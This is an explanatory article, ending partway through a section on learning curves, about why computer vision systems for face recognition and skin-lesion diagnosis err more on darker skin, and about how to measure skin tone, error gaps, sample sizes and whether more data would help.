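# Skin-tone-dependent error in computer vision when representative data is unavailable

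## What the problem is: errors that depend on skin tone, and people missing from the data

Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. Many computer vision systems analyse pictures of people, for example to compare a traveller's face with a passport photograph or to classify moles as benign or malignant. Some of these systems make more mistakes on dark skin than on light skin. Skin tone here means how light or dark the skin is. It is distinct from race and ethnicity, and is itself hard to record reliably.

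The standard remedy is to collect more images of the people for whom the system performs badly, and this often helps. But sometimes nobody has those images or will have them soon. A developer then can't train the system on them or measure how often it is wrong for these people.

### Training, testing and what an average hides

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. Developers train the classifier on images that already carry the correct label, which for skin cancer ideally comes from a biopsy. During training, a computer runs these images through the classifier, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the average discrepancy. It repeats this thousands of times. The developers then run the classifier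 on a test set, a separate collection of labelled images not used in training. The error rate is the share of these images that it labels incorrectly. The test set stands in for the target population, the people on whom the system will be used.

Both steps use averages, and a small group has little effect on an average. In an invented example, a lesion classifier is trained on 950 light-skin and 50 dark-skin images, then tested on 1,000 light-skin and 60 dark-skin images. It gets 100 of the light-skin test images and 18 of the dark-skin ones wrong, for error rates of 10% and 30%. The error gap (the difference in a stated error rate between two skin-tone groups) is therefore 20 percentage points. Overall accuracy is 88.9% (942 of 1,060), compared with 90% on light skin alone. Even if the classifier got every dark-skin image wrong, overall accuracy would still be 84.9%.

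Training has the same weakness. Dark-skin images carry 5% of the weight in the training average, so lowering the light-skin error rate by one percentage point improves that average as much as lowering the dark-skin error rate by 19 points. The problem is worse for a variant of the invented classifier that has no dark-skin images in training or testing.

### How the problem became known

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that brought the issue to wide attention, tested three commercial products that classified faces in photographs as male or female. Two existing benchmarks were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. They labelled each face with a Fitzpatrick skin type, one of six classes (I to VI) that dermatologists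 created to describe how skin burns and tans. Many researchers use these types as a stand-in for skin tone. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
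| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the top row would have thought all three products usable. Darker women again had the highest error rates when Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where image quality was consistent and the members had a wide range of skin tones. They ran this check because portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, which could have explained the original result.

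It is less clear that skin tone itself was the cause. Face++ did very well on darker men. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data, and *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reports experiments in which skin type by itself had a minimal effect on gender classification. A gap between skin-tone groups is therefore a reason to look for the cause, which may not be skin tone itself.

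As of 2026, the gap persists in face recognition even though overall error is now very small. In US government tests, ten leading systems produced on average about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. For skin-lesion diagnosis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found an AUROC of 0.89 for Fitzpatrick types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI. AUROC is roughly the chance that a system ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one.

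### What skin tone changes in the picture

Skin gets much of its colour from melanin, a pigment in the epidermis, the thin outer layer. The blood lies underneath, in the dermis. Light that reaches the blood and returns to a camera has to cross the epidermis twice, and melanin absorbs some of it each time. Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues (2024), in *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, a review by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, put the melanin content of Black skin at roughly three to six times that of white skin. They give the absorption coefficient of a typical melanosome, the granule that holds the pigment, at wavelength λ as

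μ(λ) = 519 cm⁻¹ × (λ / 500 nm)^−3.53

By this formula, a melanosome absorbs blue light at 450 nm about 3.7 times as strongly as red light at 650 nm. Skin with more melanin therefore reflects less light overall, with the largest loss at the blue end. More melanin also flattens the reflected spectrum and weakens the dips that blood causes in it.

Those dips matter because inflammation brings extra blood to the skin. This looks red on light skin but often does not on dark skin. *Diagnostic Disparities in Erythema Visibility* (Forsyth, Prajapati and colleagues, 2025) describes atopic dermatitis (eczema) as bright red on Fitzpatrick types I–III but violet, grey or brown on types IV–VI. Psoriasis appears as red scaly plaques on the lighter types and violet-brown ones on the darker types, where the scale may be the more visible sign. A classifier trained only on the red versions has learned a cue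 that may be absent from an image of dark skin.

People also make more diagnostic errors on darker skin. Forsyth and colleagues cite a study in which participants correctly diagnosed 72.1% of cases on lighter skin and 52.8% on skin of colour. When labels come from someone looking at a photograph rather than from a biopsy, the few dark-skin images in a dataset may therefore also be mislabelled more often.

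Errors can depend on the contrast between a lesion and the surrounding skin as well as on skin colour itself. A brown mole stands out less on brown skin than on pale skin, so its edge is harder to find. In *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation*, Paxton, Kapo and colleagues (2026) examined three models that trace the outline of a lesion. Overall skin tone was only weakly associated with the quality of the outline (rank correlations mostly below 0.2 in size), while low contrast between lesion and skin was consistently associated with larger errors. This suggests that contrast may be a better predictor of error than skin tone, but most of the images they could group by skin type were of types I and II, so the study provides little evidence about dark skin.

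Camera exposure is another source of error. A camera can record only a limited range of brightness, and Buolamwini and Gebru note that default settings often favour lighter skin. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured facial brightness in police-style photographs taken under consistent indoor lighting. On a scale from 0 to 255, the average was 139 for African-American men and 144 for African-American women, against 188 and 191 for Caucasian men and women. Faces that were very dark or very bright in the image lost detail. Compared with well-exposed pairs of photographs, one system's false matches rose by 49% among African-American women when both photographs were underexposed, and by 166% among Caucasian men when both were strongly overexposed.

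Lighting may account for part of an error gap, and a photographer can change it without any new training data. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) compared African-American and Caucasian women on the similarity scores that a system gave to two photographs of the same person. Selecting pairs in which the two photographs had almost the same facial brightness reduced the distance between the two groups' score distributions by up to 46.8%. Selecting pairs by how brightness was spread across the face, whatever its overall level, reduced it by up to 57.6%. In this case the Caucasian women had the lower scores before selection, as many of their photographs were overexposed.

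### Under-sampled, slow to collect, or absent

How much a developer can do by collecting images depends on how the group came to be missing.

Sometimes the under-sampled group is easy to reach. The portraits in *Gender Shades* came from public government websites. After the study appeared, Microsoft quickly improved its results on Black women by balancing its datasets, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For the invented lesion classifier, the equivalent would be a hospital across town with several hundred dark-skin cases in its archive, and it would be sensible to ask for them.

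In other cases a few images exist and more will arrive slowly, because the diagnosis is rare in that group or because privacy rules and cost limit collection. The classifier with 50 training and 60 test images is in this position, as is much published research. HAM10000, the most widely used public benchmark for skin-lesion classification, holds 10,015 images, mostly of light skin, from one clinic in Austria and one practice in Australia. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) used a larger international archive to assemble 100 real dark-skin images for testing a melanoma classifier.

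*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* reports that four applications, including ChatGPT, gave the right diagnosis for 25.0% of images of Fitzpatrick types I–II and 18.4% of images of types V–VI. The difference is nine answers out of 136 per group, and each group had only 34 images, so a handful of images could shift the result. A developer with so few images can estimate the error rate only roughly.

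The hardest case is a group with no images in either the training data or the test data. Such a group is an unseen population, and the variant classifier has one. Its error rate is probably high. It is also unknown, and more training effort does not change that. Let *s* be the share of the target population that belongs to the unseen population. Then

error in use = (1 − *s*) × error on the seen groups + *s* × error on the unseen population

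The test set measures the seen groups' error, say 10%. If *s* is 0.3 and nothing else is known, the error in use could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, because the unseen population's error could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Ten thousand more light-skin test images would barely narrow that range. If the developer then changes the training method to try to help dark-skinned patients, and the light-skin error stays at 10%, the test cannot show whether the change helped those patients, harmed them or had no effect.

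Missing labels can also hide a system's error rate for a group. Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out in 2018 that researchers had built a system that matched experts at detecting melanoma from photographs, but nobody could measure its accuracy by skin type because the data had no labels for skin characteristics. The data may have included dark-skinned patients, but the error rate for them was as unknown as if they had been left out.

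Classifiers can be expected to have a high error rate on an unseen population because they often rely on the wrong part of the picture. Attia and Mukherjee describe an experiment by other researchers in which a classifier trained on images with the lesion erased still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists. The useful signal was in the surrounding skin, the dark corners left by a particular instrument, and the rulers that doctors place next to lesions that worry them. In Fast Company Middle East's *Skin cancer detection tools powered by AI are improving*, the computer engineer Mohamed Akrout describes training a model on light-skinned patients and then digitally darkening the skin in the pictures, which sharply reduced the model's accuracy. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 called a benign mole a melanoma after his team darkened the skin around it but left the mole unchanged.

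These show clearly that the background influences the answer. They are weaker as estimates of real error, because a lesion would itself look different on dark skin, and darkening the skin around it does not reproduce that.

### How training and use can differ

Statisticians have names for the ways the images a system processes in use can differ from its training images. The distinctions matter because a correction that works for one kind of difference can fail for another.

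Overlap is the condition that every kind of image met in use also had some chance of appearing in training. If a clinic photographs all its patients and one in 20 has dark skin, a melanoma on dark skin could have turned up in the data, and overlap holds. If the clinic only admitted light-skinned patients, overlap fails. Overlap depends on how people collected the images, so it can hold even when none of the images show dark skin. For example, a clinic where one patient in 1,000 has dark skin has about a 37% chance of producing 1,000 images with no dark skin in them. The developer would then have no images of dark skin to train on, just as if overlap had failed.

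Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes between training and use, but the correct label for each image stays the same. Images of dark skin make up 5% of the hypothetical classifier's training data and 40% of the images at the clinic where it is used, but the correct label for a photograph of a melanoma is "melanoma" in both.

Label shift means that the frequency of the conditions changes while the appearance of each condition stays the same. For example, a classifier might be trained at a specialist hospital where one lesion in five is malignant, then used in a general practice where one in 100 is. Melanomas are rarer there but look the same. Label shift often doesn't describe a change in skin tone, because the appearance of a condition can change too. Eczema, for instance, looks different on dark skin than on light skin.

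In practice several of these happen together. A system moved from a European cancer clinic to a primary-care clinic in a poorer country is used on both darker skin and different diseases. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two effects. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common classes do not dominate. A model trained on skin-cancer images scored 0.62 on familiar cancer images and 0.21 on a collection made up mainly of other conditions. That drop is a failure of overlap rather than label shift, because conditions such as eczema were largely absent from the training data. On a second collection, which held diagnosis broadly fixed while skin tone varied, the gap between the model's best and worst skin-tone groups was 0.14. The model did worst on the lightest group, but another of the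 four models they tested did worst on the darkest.

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that the change in diseases matters more than skin tone. That is a fair reading for the cancer-trained model, and a reason not to attribute every failure on a dark-skinned patient to skin tone. But the skin-tone result is less certain than it looks, because it rests on 55 to 77 test images per group, and the 95% interval around the 0.14 difference runs from 0.03 to 0.28. The model was also choosing only between benign and malignant, where guessing scores 0.50, so a difference of 0.14 is more than a quarter of the range between guessing and a perfect score.

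A single image is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training images by some stated measure. Attia and Mukherjee measure how well the main patterns of variation in the training data can reconstruct an image's features, the list of numbers the classifier computes from it. They set the cutoff at the score that 5% of ordinary validation images fall below. A lesion on very dark skin that scores below the cutoff counts as out-of-distribution, but so does about one in 20 ordinary light-skin images, because of how the cutoff is set. A different measure or cutoff would sort the same images differently. An image can also pass the check and still be misdiagnosed.

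## How to measure skin tone and the gap in error

To measure an error gap, a tester sorts the test images by skin tone, counts the mistakes in each group, and checks whether chance alone could explain the difference. A flaw in any of these steps can hide a real gap or produce a false one.

### Fitzpatrick types and the Monk scale

The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by how it reacts to sun, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) traces the scale back to four types for Caucasian skin, with brown and dark skin added later. The natural way to find someone's type is to ask them. An annotator who has only a photograph must guess the reaction from how dark the skin looks.

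Thong and colleagues also cite a finding that up to half of dermatologists use the Fitzpatrick types to describe race or ethnicity. So "type V" in an old dataset may record a patient's answer about sunburn, a stranger's impression of a photograph, or a doctor's view of the patient's race. A tester should find out which of these the label records before relying on it.

The Monk Skin Tone scale replaces the question about sun with ten reference shades, and the annotator picks the one closest to the skin in the picture. This suits the task better, but people still disagree about the shade. Matias, Lobo and colleagues measured this disagreement in *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026). They gathered 42,313 face images of 3,564 people from existing collections, and one expert gave each person a single Monk tone. Two more annotators then labelled 1,000 of the people, 100 from each tone. All three followed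 a ten-page protocol that required them to ignore race and lighting, and could see reference faces in good and bad light beside the person they were labelling.

Pairs of annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time on average, and came within one step of each other 88% of the time. Matias and colleagues call the agreement excellent, citing an intraclass correlation of 0.94 (1 would be perfect). But that statistic rises when the sample is spread widely over the scale, and their sample had equal numbers from every tone. The same annotators would get a lower figure in a clinic where most patients fall within three or four neighbouring tones.

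Ten separate error rates, one per tone, are therefore hard to interpret in an audit, because a second annotator would put about six in ten people in a different group. Wider bands are safer. If tones 1 to 5 form one group and 6 to 10 the other, a one-step disagreement changes a person's group only when it is between tones 5 and 6.

### Computing a tone from pixels

Software can compute a tone from the image instead. The usual starting point is the CIELAB colour space, which describes a colour with three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The other two are a*, which runs from green to red, and b*, which runs from blue to yellow. The individual typology angle (ITA) uses L* and b*:

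ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

A higher ITA means lighter skin. For skin with L* of 65 and b* of 18, ITA is arctan(15/18), or about 40°. Thong and colleagues give 28° as the usual border between Fitzpatrick types I–III and IV–VI, so this person counts as light-skinned. If the camera underexposes the same skin so that L* falls to 45 while b* stays at 18, ITA becomes arctan(−5/18), or about −16°, which is far into the dark range. In a real underexposed photograph, b* would fall too. If every colour lost the same share of light, b* would be about 13.6 and ITA about −20°.

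Attia and Mukherjee had this problem when they tried to sort lesion images by tone, because ITA varied with shadow and hair. This especially matters in an audit, since shadow and hair may also make a lesion harder to classify. A high error rate in the "dark" group could then reflect bad photographs of light skin.

The formula can also fail on very dark skin, which has a small b* that bluish light can push below zero. With L* at 30 and b* at 5, ITA is −76°. If b* falls to −5, the division gives a positive number and ITA becomes +76°, a value that belongs to very pale skin. A tester should inspect any image with a b* near or below zero before trusting its angle.

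ITA also leaves out a*, the red-green part of the colour. Matias and colleagues blame this for systematic misclassification. Thong and colleagues, working at Sony, suggested adding a second measurement, the hue angle:

h* = arctan(b* / a*)

Skin is redder at low hue angles and yellower at high ones. Two people with an L* of 65 and a b* of 18 have the same ITA, but if a* is 12 for one and 18 for the other, their hue angles are 56° and 45°. Thong and colleagues set the border between red and yellow at 55°, which puts these two people on different sides. Thong and colleagues pair the hue angle with L* instead of ITA because both angles depend on b* and would be correlated.

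Measuring hue as well as lightness reveals gaps that a light-to-dark scale misses. In FFHQ, a widely used set of 70,000 face photographs, Thong and colleagues found that 53% of the faces were light and reddish, while under 5% were dark and yellowish. They also changed the skin colour in face images and found that classifiers tended to rate people with redder skin as smiling more. Uniform underexposure barely changes the hue angle, because a* and b* shrink by roughly the same proportion, but coloured light can shift it. A warm bulb, for example, makes anyone's skin look yellower.

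All these pixel measurements describe apparent skin colour, the colour in the picture, which can differ from the person's own skin tone. An audit can use both. Apparent colour helps explain the model's errors, because the model receives only pixels. The person's own tone shows which patients the errors affect. If a dark-skinned patient's overexposed photograph is put in the light group, the audit will count any misdiagnosis of that patient as an error on light skin.

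A camera test chart, a card with patches of known colour placed in the frame, can bring the two closer together. A standard grey patch reflects 18% of the light and should have an L* of about 50. In the underexposed photograph above it would come out at about 33, and software could use the difference to brighten the whole image before computing ITA. Matias and colleagues accept that pixel methods work well under calibrated conditions but consider such set-ups impractical for collecting photographs of faces from around the world. A chart is cheap for a clinic with one camera and one examination room, but it can't help with an archive of photographs taken without one.

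### How well automatic tone labels work

Matias and colleagues also tested whether software could assign Monk tones in ordinary photographs. Random guessing among ten tones is exactly right 10% of the time and within one step 28% of the time. An older ten-tone method based on colour statistics did about the same on their test set, at 12% and 28%. An older eight-tone method came within one step on 20% of images, below the 34% expected from guessing among eight tones. Earlier neural networks did much better once the researchers trained them on the new data, and the best came within one step on 79% of images.

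Their own model, SkinToneNet, predicted skin tone to within one step for 87% of images, or 90% with extra weight on the rarer tones. That is about as close as the human annotators came to one another. On two outside datasets, FACET and Casual Conversations v2, the figure was only 70% and 71%. A developer who uses the model on a new set of face photographs will probably get a result closer to these than to 90%.

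It is also unclear which cues SkinToneNet uses. It did best with the whole photograph, and its weighted score fell from 90% to 76% when it received only the skin. Matias and colleagues think the surroundings help it separate lighting from skin, which is plausible. But one collection of African faces supplied the largest number of people in tones 7 to 10, so the model could also have learned to recognise facial features or the style of that collection. Heat maps showed that the image regions that most influenced the model were on the face and nearby skin, which suggests that it doesn't rely on the background but doesn't rule out facial features. If tone labels partly reflect face shape, they would bring ethnicity back into an audit of skin tone.

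The model could search a large unlabelled face archive for images that probably show dark skin, which people would then check. It is of little direct use for lesion images, since a close-up of a mole contains no face.

Checking the labels matters because even a low rate of wrong labels can distort the error rate measured for a small group. Suppose the invented lesion classifier has a true error rate of 10% on 1,000 light-skin test images and 30% on 60 dark-skin ones, and an automatic method puts 5% of the light-skin images in the dark group and 10% of the dark-skin images in the light group. The "dark" group now holds 54 dark-skin and 50 light-skin images, so its expected error rate is about 20%. The light group's stays at about 10%. The measured gap is therefore about 10 points, when the true gap is 20.

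This calculation assumes that the method mislabels images at random. If it mostly mislabels badly lit images of light skin as dark, and the classifier also tends to get those images wrong, the measured gap could shrink less or even grow. Two people could check all 104 images in the "dark" group in an afternoon, which would remove most of the problem.

### Separating false positives from false negatives

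A single error rate combines mistakes that have different consequences. For the lesion classifier, a false negative is a melanoma labeled benign, and a false positive is a harmless mole labeled malignant. Suppose 12 of the 60 dark-skin test images show melanomas. The classifier's 18 errors give an error rate of 30%, regardless of how many are false negatives. It misses 75% of the melanomas if the errors are nine false negatives and nine false positives, but 8% if they are one false negative and 17 false positives.

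Most classifiers compute a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the answer becomes "malignant". A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Error rates for two groups are comparable only if the tester applies the threshold that the deployed system will use to both groups.

Tjiu and Lu's comparison of diagnosis across skin types uses AUROC, which doesn't depend on the classification threshold and so can be identical for two groups with different error rates. For example, suppose scores on light skin are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for benign lesions and on 2 for melanomas. With the threshold at 1, the classifier wrongly flags 16% of benign lesions and misses 16% of melanomas. If every score on dark skin is 0.5 higher, the same threshold wrongly flags 31% of benign lesions and misses 7% of melanomas. AUROC is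 0.92 for both groups, because adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't change their order.

Shifted scores of this kind are central to the error gap in face recognition, where a system declares two photographs a match if their similarity score reaches the threshold. A false match (a false positive) matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match (a false negative) fails to match two photographs of the same person. The best public measurements come from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests algorithms from developers around the world. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, its testers hold the threshold fixed because a system in use usually can't adjust to the person in front of the camera.

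NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports false negatives and false positives in separate tables and explains them separately. False negatives depend heavily on image quality. They rise when the camera underexposes a dark-skinned person, overexposes a fair-skinned person, or isn't tilted for someone very tall. False positives differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. NIST attributes this to scores that are higher for one group than another, which can happen when the training images included few people from that group.

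If one group has more false non-matches, a developer can start by improving the lighting. Better lighting is unlikely to remove a large gap in false matches between groups when the portraits are already sharp and well lit. But some image problems can raise false matches too. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, showed this for very low resolution and turned heads. NIST also tests the algorithms without seeing how they were built or trained, so it inferred from their behaviour what their training data lacked.

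False positive rates differ between groups much more than false negative rates do. In 2019 NIST found that false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and false negative rates by a factor below 3. Its December 2025 explanation still describes the false positive differences as much larger. Grother's 2026 talk includes results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, at a threshold meant to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. The algorithm falsely matched pairs of Polish men about once in 24,000 comparisons and pairs of Ghanaian men about once in 1,550. With the same algorithm and threshold, the rate for Nigerian women over 65 was one in 72, according to NIST's December explanation.

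These numbers do not isolate skin tone, because NIST groups people by country of birth. The rate for two Vietnamese men in Grother's results was about one in 1,600, almost the same as for Ghanaians. In another NIST example, a database-search algorithm produced false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for European women, and 19 times as often for West African women. If dark skin were the main cause, West Africans should have had by far the highest rates. NIST's tables therefore show a gap between regions of birth, to which skin tone may contribute.

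Small false match rates matter when a system searches a database, because every entry is another chance of a mistake. NIST gives an invented example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women and one in 10 million between men, and women and men never match each other. Multiplying each rate by the number of entries of that sex gives a false positive in about 20% of searches for women who aren't in the database and 0.8% of searches for men who aren't, even though the database has four times as many men.

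NIST's tables for false matches and false non-matches use different photographs and different thresholds (set for overall false match rates of 0.00003 and 0.00001), so an algorithm's figures from the two tables do not describe a single system in operation. The demographic tables were last updated on 5 March 2025, and NIST has since published new results for one-to-one comparison. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reported in September that the leading algorithms had changed while the disparities persisted.

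### How many images a comparison needs

NIST works with hundreds of thousands of photographs, but a dermatology team may have only 60 of dark skin, so it must consider how much of a measured gap in error is due to chance.

Suppose a new version of the lesion classifier gets 48 of the 60 dark-skin images right (80%) and 880 of the 1,000 light-skin images (88%). The 95% interval for its accuracy on dark skin runs from about 68% to 88%. An interval for the gap is more useful because it includes the uncertainty in both accuracy figures. It runs from just below zero to about 20 percentage points. These results are consistent with the classifier working equally well on both groups, but also with its error rate being more than twice as high on dark skin.

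The original version's gap of 20 points has an interval of roughly 10 to 33 points, so 60 images were enough to establish that a gap existed but not to measure it precisely.

A developer can work out the number of images in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between accuracies p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, the number needed in each group is about

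n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 88% and 80%, this gives about 325 images per group. The gap is squared in the denominator, so smaller gaps require many more images. Telling 88% from 84% takes nearly 1,200 per group. A larger light-skin group slightly reduces the number of dark-skin images needed. With 1,000 light-skin images, about 225 dark-skin images would be enough to detect the eight-point gap. With only 60 dark-skin images, the chance of detecting it is about one in three, so a result of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the classifier is fair.

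A perfect score on a small group is also weak evidence of a low error rate. A classifier that makes no errors on 30 images could still have a true error rate close to 10%, since a classifier with that rate would get all 30 right about 4% of the time. The upper limit on the error rate is approximately three divided by the number of images, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 images without a mistake.

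These formulas assume that images are independent, but a classifier that fails on one photograph of a mole will probably fail on other photographs of it. If 60 images come from 20 patients, and the results for one patient's images have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 images carry about as much information as 30 independent ones.

Having photographs of the same person in both the training and test sets distorts results more. Matias and colleagues trained SkinToneNet on a random selection of images, so the same people appeared in both sets, and its balanced accuracy was 0.91. On people whose images were kept out of training, it was 0.36. The model had largely learned to recognise individuals. Testers should therefore split the data by person, and count people as well as images when judging how reliable a result is.

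### Subgroups and the choice of fairness metric

The results for darker women in *Gender Shades* are a good reason to look at combinations of skin tone and sex, but a small test set has too few images of each combination. Of the 60 dark-skin images, 12 show melanomas. If half of those are from women, the miss rate for dark-skinned women is calculated from six images. A classifier that catches five of the six has a measured detection rate of 83%, with an interval from 44% to 97%. Detecting a difference between melanoma detection rates of 88% and 80% would take about 325 melanomas from each group. If one image in five shows a melanoma, that is about 1,600 images per group before any split by sex. Adding more diagnoses divides the images further, but if diagnosis is left out, a difference in disease mix can be mistaken for an effect of skin tone.

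Comparing many small groups also produces gaps by chance. If a classifier has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten groups, and each group has 30 images, the worst group will show an error rate of about 19% on average and the best about 3%. A tester who reports only those two groups will report a sixfold disparity that does not exist. Kunwor and colleagues' comparison of a model's best and worst skin-tone groups is exposed to this effect. Testers can limit it by naming the few comparisons that matter before running the test and treating any others as leads to check on new images.

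Even with exact error rates, testers can disagree about which system is fairer. Here are three invented classifiers:

| Classifier | Light-skin error | Dark-skin error | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 |
| B | 2% | 8% | 6 points | 4 |
| C | 25% | 25% | 0 points | 1 |

B is fairer than A by the difference in error rates and less fair by their ratio. If the ratio is computed from accuracy instead of error, B is fairer, because accuracy on dark skin is 94% of accuracy on light skin for B and 89% for A. C ranks first on both measures in the table, although it has the highest error rate on both groups. Worst-group error, which is the error rate of the group on which the model does worst, ranks the models B, A, C from best to worst. A dark-skinned patient would be right to choose B because it has the lowest error rate on dark skin.

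The summary measures that NIST publishes are scale-free, like the ratio. One divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, so a value of 1 means parity. Another, the Gini coefficient, comes from research on income inequality and measures how unequal the groups' error rates are. Both can get worse when a developer lowers the error rate only for the group that already had the lowest, even though no other group's rate has risen. The first measure is also undefined when any group has no observed errors, as can happen in small tests, because the geometric mean is then zero.

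The choice of error matters as much as the formula. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported NIST's figures for an algorithm from Corsight AI in 2022. Its worst false non-match rate was 1.01 times the geometric mean, almost perfect parity, but its worst false match rate was 20.63 times the mean. Corsight was claiming leadership in reducing bias at the time, and a buyer who saw only the first number would have had no reason to doubt that claim. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, describes newer research in which the testing company Fime and academic partners concluded that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias.

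A tester can avoid much of this trouble by explaining how the tone labels were made and publishing, for each group, the number of people and images and the number of false positives and false negatives at the threshold in use. Readers can then compute whichever measure they prefer. For a medical classifier, worst-group error deserves particular attention, calculated separately for missed cancers and false alarms, because a developer can't improve it by making the system worse for other groups.

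## How to tell whether more data would close the gap

More dark-skin images will close an error gap only if a shortage of them caused it. A developer can partly check this with existing images before paying for new ones.

### Variance, bias and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a classifier's error on a group into variance, bias and noise. To illustrate these terms, a developer might train the same kind of classifier 100 times, each time on a fresh random sample of images, and then show all 100 classifiers the same photograph.

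Variance is the share of classifiers that disagree with the majority answer. Bias is present when the majority answer differs from the best possible answer from that photograph. (Bias here is a statistical term, unrelated to prejudice.) Noise is the error that remains even in the best answer, because the photograph doesn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis.

Suppose biopsies find 90% of lesions with a certain appearance to be benign. The best answer is "benign", which is wrong 10% of the time. If 70 of the 100 classifiers answer "benign" and 30 answer "malignant", there is no bias and the variance is 30%. A classifier picked at random is then wrong 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9). Enough extra images could bring all 100 to agree on "benign" and cut this to 10%, but no further. If all 100 answer "malignant", the error is 90% and the variance is zero, so the problem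 is bias.

Averaged over all the images in each group, this gives

error gap = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance

The full formula weights the noise and variance terms. For example, where the majority prediction is wrong, disagreement lowers the error because the dissenting predictions are right.

More images of the group reduce variance. A more flexible model, such as one that can learn a separate sign of inflammation for dark skin, reduces bias. To reduce noise, the developer needs new information, such as the patient's history or a view through a dermatoscope, the lit magnifier that dermatologists hold against the skin. If the edge of a mole is invisible in a phone photograph, more photographs of that kind will not reveal it. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between two groups, a classifier can have equal expected error on both only if it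 gets extra information or does worse than it could on at least one.

Bias can also come from a shortage of images. With 950 light-skin images and 50 dark-skin ones, all 100 classifiers might apply the light-skin rule to everyone and give the same wrong answer. More dark-skin images could change that, so consistent mistakes are weak evidence that more data won't help.

Of bias, variance and noise, only variance is easy to measure. The developer retrains the classifier on random resamples of the training images and counts how often the answers change. Bias and noise both depend on the best possible classifier, which is usually unknown, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of bounding the noise when predicting people's incomes from census data. For men, two of the methods gave incompatible ranges, 0.1% to 4% and 10% to 19%.

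Comparing two models on the same group is more reliable, because the noise is the same for both. If a larger network trained on the same images makes fewer errors on dark skin, some of the smaller network's error was bias or variance. The developer can also check errors on the training images. If a classifier gets 10 of its 50 dark-skin training images wrong, that suggests bias or bad labels. A perfect score is less informative, since large networks can memorise 50 images, including any with wrong labels.

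### Learning curves by group

A learning curve plots the error rate against the number of training images. Chen and colleagues fit one to each group, using the formula

error(*n*) = α / *n*^β + δ

where *n* is the number of training images from the group, and α and β set how quickly the error falls. The last term, δ, is the floor. It consists of the noise and whatever bias would remain with unlimited images.

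The newer version of the invented lesion classifier has an error rate of 20% on dark skin and 12% on light skin. Suppose its dark-skin error follows 0.10 + 0.71/√*n*, where *n* is the number of dark-skin images. The error is then 20% with the present 50 images, 15% with 200 and 11% with 5,000. The first 150 extra images reduce the error by five percentage points, and the next 4,800 reduce it by only four more. Under this formula, dark-skin error can't fall below 10%. If the floor for light skin is 6%, a gap of four points would remain even with unlimited images of both groups.

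The measured gap can still reach zero along the way, so equal error rates at one moment don't show that the two groups have the same floor. With about 1,260 dark-skin images, the dark-skin error would be 12%, matching the present light-skin error. If the developer then added thousands of light-skin images, the light-skin error would fall towards 6% and the gap would reopen.

To fit a curve, the developer trains the classifier with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 dark-skin images, keeping the same 950 light-skin images each time. The results depend heavily on which 10 images are used, so the developer repeats each size with many random selections and averages the results. Chen and colleagues averaged over 50 random splits and kept at least 20% of the data for testing. The developer then uses standard software to find the values of α, β and δ that best fit the averages.

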